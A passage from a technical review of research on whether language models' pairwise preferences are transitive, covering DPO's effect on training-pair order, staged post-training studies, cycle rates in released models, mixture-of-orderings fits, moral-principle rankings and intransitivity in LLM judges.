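
Pooling choices can hide violations of the mixture model. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, a later study by some of the same researchers, Gemini's choices satisfied the model in none of 12 separate sets, but did so once the researchers averaged all 12. Across five language models, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to cancel a bias toward an option's position, but the averaged choice rates may be too close to 50% to test transitivity.

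The Llama models also had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning, though it isn't clear that reasoning would have helped. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had ten models compare summaries with and without written reasoning, and measured how often the choices among five summaries contained no cycle. Reasoning lowered this figure for every model. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 91% to 65%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may apply different standards to different pairs when they reason. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, before models trained to reason became common.

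Even a reliable difference between base and chat models would not show the effect of preference training alone. Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models with SFT followed by RLHF, and the Llama 3 instruct models with a combination of SFT, rejection sampling (keeping the best of several answers), PPO and DPO. It released the base and finished models but no checkpoint from between SFT and preference training. The prompts also differed, with questions in chat format for the instruct models and plain text for the base models.

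The 11 failures are also not independent, because most came from one model answering similar questions. The published list of ten seeds contains one number twice, so unless that is a misprint, a tenth of the choices repeat others.

### Does training teach the intended ranking?

Other research compares the probabilities a model gives to chosen and rejected answers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and tracked pairs from the training set. In a typical Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order by the time the model reached its lowest validation loss. It reduced the loss mainly by widening the gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

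They also derived how low the loss has to go. If the reference policy makes the rejected answer $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, DPO corrects the order only when the loss on that pair falls to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if the rejected answer was originally 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, the loss must fall to about 0.41 before the two are equally likely. The ratio can be far larger for long answers, because their probabilities are products over hundreds of tokens. If it is $e^{50}$, the loss must fall below 0.007.

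The finding weakens the case that the model adopts the reward's ordering, although a misordered pair is not itself a cycle. If a policy hasn't learned the order of its own training pairs, it is doubtful that its later choices will follow that order.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO itself ranks the two answers in a pair by their implicit rewards. By that measure, a model can rank a pair correctly and still be more likely to write the rejected answer.

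Holliday and colleagues found that DPO's results closely matched the theory, which suggests that the failure isn't inherent in the method. However, they trained a separate adapter for each set of rankings and chose settings that brought the results close to the theory. When they trained a single adapter for Qwen2.5 on all 154 of its sets together, the results moved further from the theory. Ordinary preference training uses many prompts, so it is more like the combined run.

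A policy can also rank answers in the wrong order when it can't adjust each answer's probability separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ above 0 correctly puts the first answer above the third, but it also puts the second answer, the best one, last.

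When every pair of answers is compared equally often, DPO gives the best answer a probability of 48%. A different balance of comparisons lowers that to 21% and puts the best answer last, even though the true preferences contain no cycle. If DPO can lose an order that was present in the feedback, a trained model's choices need not follow the order of the scores that would best fit the data.

A policy can improve on DPO's objective while its answers get worse. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), annotators compare only A and B, the two answers that the original model writes. Training correctly raises A's probability relative to B's, but the loss doesn't prevent most of the probability from moving to C, an answer that people like much less than either.

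### What staged training changes

Two studies from October 2026 follow models' preferences through training with controlled data. Neither measures transitivity, but both are relevant to how a model might become consistent.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on survey questions about which two demographic groups disagree. They varied the share of training answers that matched each group from 0% to 100%. All the models began with SFT, and some then went through DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) or both in either order. On questions covered in training, every pipeline exaggerated the imbalance in the data, and SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO exaggerated it least.

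Like sharpening, this exaggeration could make real cycles more frequent. SFT alone also exaggerated the imbalance, so the effect doesn't require a reward.

The study also found that a second round of SFT on balanced data could remove an earlier preference for one group, but DPO on balanced data changed models little. If a model's choices were transitive after SFT, they might likewise stay transitive after DPO on a symmetric cycle, simply because DPO had not changed them.

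This study measures agreement with each group's majority answer. The models choose from a question's full list of options, so the data contain no sets of three separate pairwise choices to check for a cycle.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. In separate experiments, they used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1. With each method, the models came to favour the trained side by default, including on topics absent from the training data. They also became worse at answering from the opposing side when instructed to.

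These questions have only two options each, so they can't show a cycle either. But the results suggest that training a model to answer from a single perspective might also make its choices more transitive, by removing cycles that come from imitating different people. SFT made the model answer from a single perspective without using any scores. So if preference-trained models turn out to have fewer cycles, the scalar form of the reward might not be the cause. To test this, the experiment needs a copy of the model that gets only SFT.

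The trained models also had trouble recognising which answer expressed the opposing view, but further training on recognition questions restored much of the lost ability. Researchers who count cycles before and after training should check that the model still understands the options. Otherwise they could mistake a comprehension problem for a change in preferences.

### Training for transitivity directly

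*Aligning with Logic* has the most direct evidence that training can make a model's comparisons more transitive. The experimenters took human comparisons of summaries and randomly flipped 10% of the labels to simulate noise. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on these noisy labels. For another copy, they first ranked each set of summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and then fine-tuned it on new labels that agreed with the ranking.

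| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Sets of five without a cycle | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.1% | 64.3% |
| After noisy labels | 91.9% | 70.3% |
| After consistent labels | 95.4% | 70.1% |

Training on the noisy labels produced most of the improvement, even though only 87.6% of sets of five in those labels were free of cycles. The model's comparisons were therefore more transitive than the labels it learned from, probably because random errors average out over many examples while the features of a good summary stay the same. The training was supervised and used no reward model, so this kind of improvement doesn't require a scalar reward.

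The smaller gain from consistent labels fits the installation argument more closely, because the ranking step gives each summary a single number and discards any cycle. But that step also increased the data from 14,800 comparisons to 30,900 and added both orders of each pair. These changes could account for some of the gain.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) instead proposes building rationality conditions such as GARP into the training objective. This could reduce violations regardless of the feedback, but it would not show what ordinary preference training does.

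The summary experiment also does not show what happens when people's preferences really are cyclic. Its cycles came mostly from labels the experimenters had flipped at random, which a model can learn to ignore. A stable majority cycle would appear in the labels repeatedly, and a model fine-tuned on such comparisons might learn to reproduce it.

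## Measurements of released models: how transitive their choices are

A released model has been through every stage of training, so measuring its choices can't isolate the effect of any one stage. These measurements can show how closely the model follows a single consistent order, as it should if the installation argument is right. Cycles are rare in the most capable models, but stricter tests often reject the hypothesis of a single order.

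### Cycles are rarer in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 chat models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth. They then estimated how often a model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, to below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were random.

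The larger models also chose more decisively, which, as with sharpening, could alone produce much of the fall without any change in the order of their preferences. Measured transitivity also depends on which outcomes are compared. Almost any model will place an asteroid impact far below a kayak, so many sets of three are easy to rank.

Models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome has that label, and Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues average the choices for each pair over both orders, so "always A" becomes an even split. Averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices, which supports their interpretation.

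But stating a preference has no consequences for the model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, named the one it preferred to answer, and answered it. In another, it chose between two tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, and started on the one it picked.

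On questions, a model's score on a general capability index correlated at −0.67 with the logarithm of its cycle rate. Six other capability measures gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82, so the trend doesn't depend on the choice of index.

Some of the measured intransitivity depends on position bias. Wang and colleagues randomised which option came first and counted cycles directly from the observed choices. Under that procedure, a model that always picks the first option is effectively choosing at random, so it produces a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. Several models came close to this rate on the work tasks. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first task by odds of 257 to 1.

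When the researchers removed the models with strong position bias, the correlation on questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, fell to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On work tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues still prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever causes them. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's choices. But we can't tell how a model ranks the tasks if it habitually picks the first option, so the filtered results are better evidence of whether models have a ranking.

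As in the earlier study, more capable models also had stronger preferences, both on questions and on work tasks. So neither study shows whether models acquire a consistent order as they become more capable or more reliably follow an order they already had.

The preferences themselves are hard to trace to a reward. Models tended to avoid tedious work such as sorting words, although developers train them to do it. They also nearly always preferred questions based on models' unconstrained writing to questions from real users. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain such preferences. Since reward scores don't compare one prompt with another, a consistent ranking of questions must come from another source or from generalising well beyond what the reward model scored.

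### A test for a single ordering

A low cycle rate doesn't show that a model has one set of utilities plus random error. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this directly on seven open-weight models, using 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 American cities and 50 radioactive isotopes. The models chose which person a runaway car should hit and which isotope had the longer half-life.

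The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model has a fixed score for each option, adds random noise to each score, and chooses the option with the higher total. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the win rate depends only on the difference in scores and rises with it. The model must then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as a Bradley-Terry model does.

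A model that mixes several orderings need not satisfy strong transitivity. For example, a model might rank three options A, B, C on 70% of occasions and B, C, A on the other 30%. It would then choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices give a clear order, but strong transitivity would require the model to choose A over C every time.

To measure violations, the researchers sort each set of three items by average win rate and calculate how far the last win rate falls short of what the strong condition requires. If $T$ is the collection of these sorted triples, the average shortfall is

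$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of choices in which $i$ beats $j$. Fifty items make 19,600 triples.

Even a perfectly consistent chooser would have some shortfall, because win rates based on a limited number of choices are imprecise. The researchers therefore estimate how much shortfall sampling alone would produce. They fit a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the difference between the two items' average win rates, requiring only that the curve never falls as that difference grows. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve and compare their shortfalls with the one in the real data.

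The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case. It was still larger when the researchers analysed each prompt wording and option order separately, so mixing different prompts doesn't explain it. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

The size of the excess varied far more than its statistical significance. It averaged 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. The simulation is most accurate when the items' scores are close together, so excesses as small as Qwen's could come from the approximation.

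Larger excesses still don't prove that a model has several orderings, because the noise might be greater for some options than for others. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C follow bell curves with averages of 2, 1 and 0. The standard deviation is 3 for A and 0.5 for B and C. The model then chooses A over B 63% of the time and B over C 92% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time. This breaks the strong condition by 18 points, although the averages never change order. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fit allows this kind of unequal noise, so it permits violations of the strong condition, but it rules out majority cycles.

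### Fitting several orderings

The same researchers then fitted a mixture model with up to five orderings. To make a choice, the model first draws ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that ordering's scores, $\theta_k$. The overall chance of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

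The coin allows for models that say they are picking at random when a choice is difficult.

The table gives the effective number of orderings in each fit, accounting for their weights. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a 90% to 10% split counts as about 1.4. An asterisk marks fits where the estimation did not converge well.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
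|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |

To check whether the extra orderings were just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. It helped most on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and populations.

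This makes some of the numbers in the table doubtful. Most models needed more than one ordering for jokes and for populations, yet the extra orderings barely improved predictions on those tasks. Values close to 5 may also be unreliable, because the fit allows at most five orderings, and in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

Errors about particular items explain some of the extra orderings on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, 41st in its most common ordering and third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%. Triples that included Denver broke the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples. If only Denver moved between orderings, a single ordering with one very noisy item would describe the choices equally well.

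In moral dilemmas, the orderings can express different values. Fitting human choices as well produced three orderings. The most common, at 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, at 26%, protected doctors, executives and other high-status people who obeyed the law. One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices. It resembled the most common human ordering and tended to sacrifice executives and criminals.

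The mixture model's best fit to Gemma 4's choices on moral dilemmas was a single ordering with equal noise. This is consistent with the installation argument, since training could have replaced several human orderings with the most popular one. The results for jokes are harder to reconcile with that argument. Gemma 4's choices there took about three orderings to describe, even though judging which joke is funnier is closer to what annotators are asked to do than judging which pedestrian should die. The single ordering also doesn't fully describe the moral choices, which violated the strong condition by 3.3 points more than sampling noise would predict.

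The researchers suggest that models have several orderings because they learn from many writers and annotators with incompatible values. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. They acknowledge that noise correlated between items could produce the same pattern, and no one has matched the fitted orderings to anything inside the models.

### Rankings of moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) tests transitivity without sampling noise, by reading each choice from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible replies. Models compared two short descriptions of wrongdoing at a time, each violating one of seven moral principles, and chose the worse one. Each model had 12 sets, because there were six groups of descriptions, ordered from most to least severe, and two option orders.

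None of the five models met any of the three standards on all 12 sets:

| Standard | Sets that met it, out of 60 | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choices are transitive | 36 | GPT-5.2 (10 of 12) |
| Same, with every choice at least 90% certain | 8 | GPT-5.2 (6 of 12) |
| A mixture of consistent rankings can produce the choices | 13 | GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 (5 of 12 each) |

The first result is far better than chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices are transitive, so a model choosing at random would almost never pass. A set fails if even one of its 35 triples forms a cycle. If each of the 24 failing sets had only one cycle, the overall cycle rate would be 1.1%, close to what Mazeika and colleagues found in large models. The actual rate could also be much higher. Llama 4's choices, averaged over all 12 sets, formed cycles in 11 of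 the 35 triples.

Reversing the order of the options could nearly reverse a model's ranking. In one set, Grok 4.1 treated physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other. Position bias can create an apparent ranking as well as an apparent cycle. If an experimenter takes pairs from a fixed list of principles and always shows the higher one first, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly transitive ranking in the order of the list.

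On average across all the sets, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For three of those models, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any single set, so the agreement may not reflect a shared hierarchy of values. The descriptions may also explain part of the agreement. People had rated the physical harms as more serious than the disloyal acts in every group, so a model could give this order by judging how bad each act was, without ranking the principles.

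Averaging preference rates across sets of questions can create cycles as well as remove them. Suppose a model prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 90% in one set, and that the rates in another are 20%, 90% and 0%. Each set is transitive, with the order A, B, C in the first and B, C, A in the second. But the averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An averaged result therefore can't establish how transitive a model's choices are in any particular set.

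The researchers also had to leave out models that don't provide the probabilities, such as Claude. They could read the probabilities only with reasoning turned off, and reasoning could change the results in either direction.

### AI judges

Developers often ask a language model which of two answers is better, to compare systems or to label training data. So cycles in these verdicts matter in practice, and researchers have measured them more often than cycles in models' other preferences.

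*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models from 2023 compare three systems' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction in pairs, and averaged the verdicts over both answer orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three systems clearly differed in quality and for 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% whichever systems it compared, not far below the 25% expected from coin flips.

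Position bias accounts for much of this intransitivity. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one of the three verdicts depended on the order of the answers for more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles in which no verdict depended on the order. Asking the judge for written reasoning reduced position bias but increased intransitivity, as it did in the earlier experiments with summaries. A checklist of criteria reduced intransitivity slightly.

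Once Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all the instructions, they found no majority cycle among 20 systems. The results still differed slightly from what a single score per system would predict. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but the actual figure was 72%.

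Such differences can affect a leaderboard that compares every system with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems in turn as the opponent, only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry scores gave a ranking closer to human voters' ranking, although the improvement was small once they controlled for answer length.

Newer judges also produce cycles when comparing long answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

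These rates may not be comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. Jahan and colleagues treat three answers as untestable if the first two comparisons don't form a chain, for example if B beats both A and C. If their rates leave out untestable cases, choosing at random would give a rate of 50% instead of 25%. If the answers also come in random order, the rates would correspond to cycles in about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples. That would put GPT-4o closer to JEV's 0.8%.

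Alternatively, the judge can score each answer separately and prefer the one with the higher score. If each answer keeps the same score in every comparison, these preferences must be transitive, for the same reason that a reward model's are. Ties are also transitive, since if A ties with B and B ties with C, A ties with C.

Xu and colleagues caution that turning separate scores into pairwise preferences may itself introduce intransitivity. This can happen if the judge scores an answer again for each comparison. For example, A might get 8 against B's 7, B 7 against C's 6, and C 8 against A's 7. If three answers were equally good and their scores were random and independent, cycles would be as common as if a coin flip decided each preference, ignoring ties.

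Scoring answers separately removes position bias between them, and it may be the better method when answers differ mainly in overall quality. But rankings based on separate scores are always transitive, whatever the scores are, so a study of whether a model has cyclic preferences has to use pairwise questions.

### How few cycles and failed tests fit together

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can meet one standard of transitivity and fail another. The table applies three such standards to four simple choosers. The percentages show how often each chooser picks A over B, B over C and A over C.

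| Chooser | Majority cycle? | Meets the strong condition? | Fits a mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of scores, equal noise (60%, 70%, 78%) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 70–30 mixture of two rankings (70%, 100%, 70%) | No | No | Yes |
| Confident ranking, one hesitant pair (99%, 99%, 90%) | No | No | No |
| Birthday population (67%, 67%, 33%) | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the last chooser has a majority cycle, so counting majority cycles would classify the other three as perfectly transitive, even though two of them would fail a test of the strong condition.

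Having several orderings usually doesn't cause majority cycles either. If one ordering accounts for more than half of a model's choices and the model follows it without error, the majority in every pair agrees with that ordering. Without errors, a cycle therefore requires at least three orderings, none with more than half the weight. The most common human ordering in the moral dilemmas had a weight of 59%, so it would prevent cycles if people followed it exactly.

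The third chooser helps explain a sharper disagreement between two studies. A mixture of several orderings predicted the seven open models' choices better than a single ordering did, but most sets in the moral principles study didn't fit any mixture. If two rates are 99%, a mixture requires the third to be at least 98%, so a set fails the test if its third rate is even slightly lower than that. The study of the seven open models tested only whether a mixture predicts better than a single ordering, which it can do even if neither fits exactly. The two studies also used different models and questions.

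The measured rate of cycles also depends on how researchers count them. The 70–30 mixture has no majority cycle, but sampling one choice independently for each pair produces a cycle 21% of the time. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in observed choices, so their figures combine random error, position bias, changes between orderings and any stable cycles.

### What comparing released models can't show

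The models in both capability studies had all had chat training, and Wang and colleagues point out that they had no base models for comparison. Whether a model had preference training therefore can't explain why some models produced fewer cycles than others. The amount or type of preference training might, but developers change those at the same time as other aspects of a model. The comparisons of base and chat models described earlier test the effect of preference training more directly, though they have weaknesses too.

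More capable models tend to be newer, to have more training data and to reason before they answer. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a model's release date had a correlation of −0.69 with its cycle rate, about as strong as the correlation for capability. Models that reason had less than half the average position bias of models that don't, which would reduce cycles even if both groups had the same preferences.

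More capable models also misread fewer options and have learned more facts. A model that has learned each city's population will rank the cities consistently because populations have an order.

Gemma 4 31B needed fewer orderings than Gemma 3 12B on moral dilemmas, but it is both larger and from a later generation, so comparing models within one family still doesn't separate the effects of size and generation. The two models' overall rankings of whom to sacrifice were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06, so if training gave each model a consistent order, the two orders were different.

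A single released model can still count against the strongest version of the installation argument, which holds that training on scores is enough to give a model one consistent order. The OLMo 3 7B model in the multiple-orderings study had been trained with DPO, yet on each of the four tasks it had the largest reported excess violation of the strong condition. Unequal noise around one order could explain some of that excess, as could the model's size, since it was the smallest of the seven.
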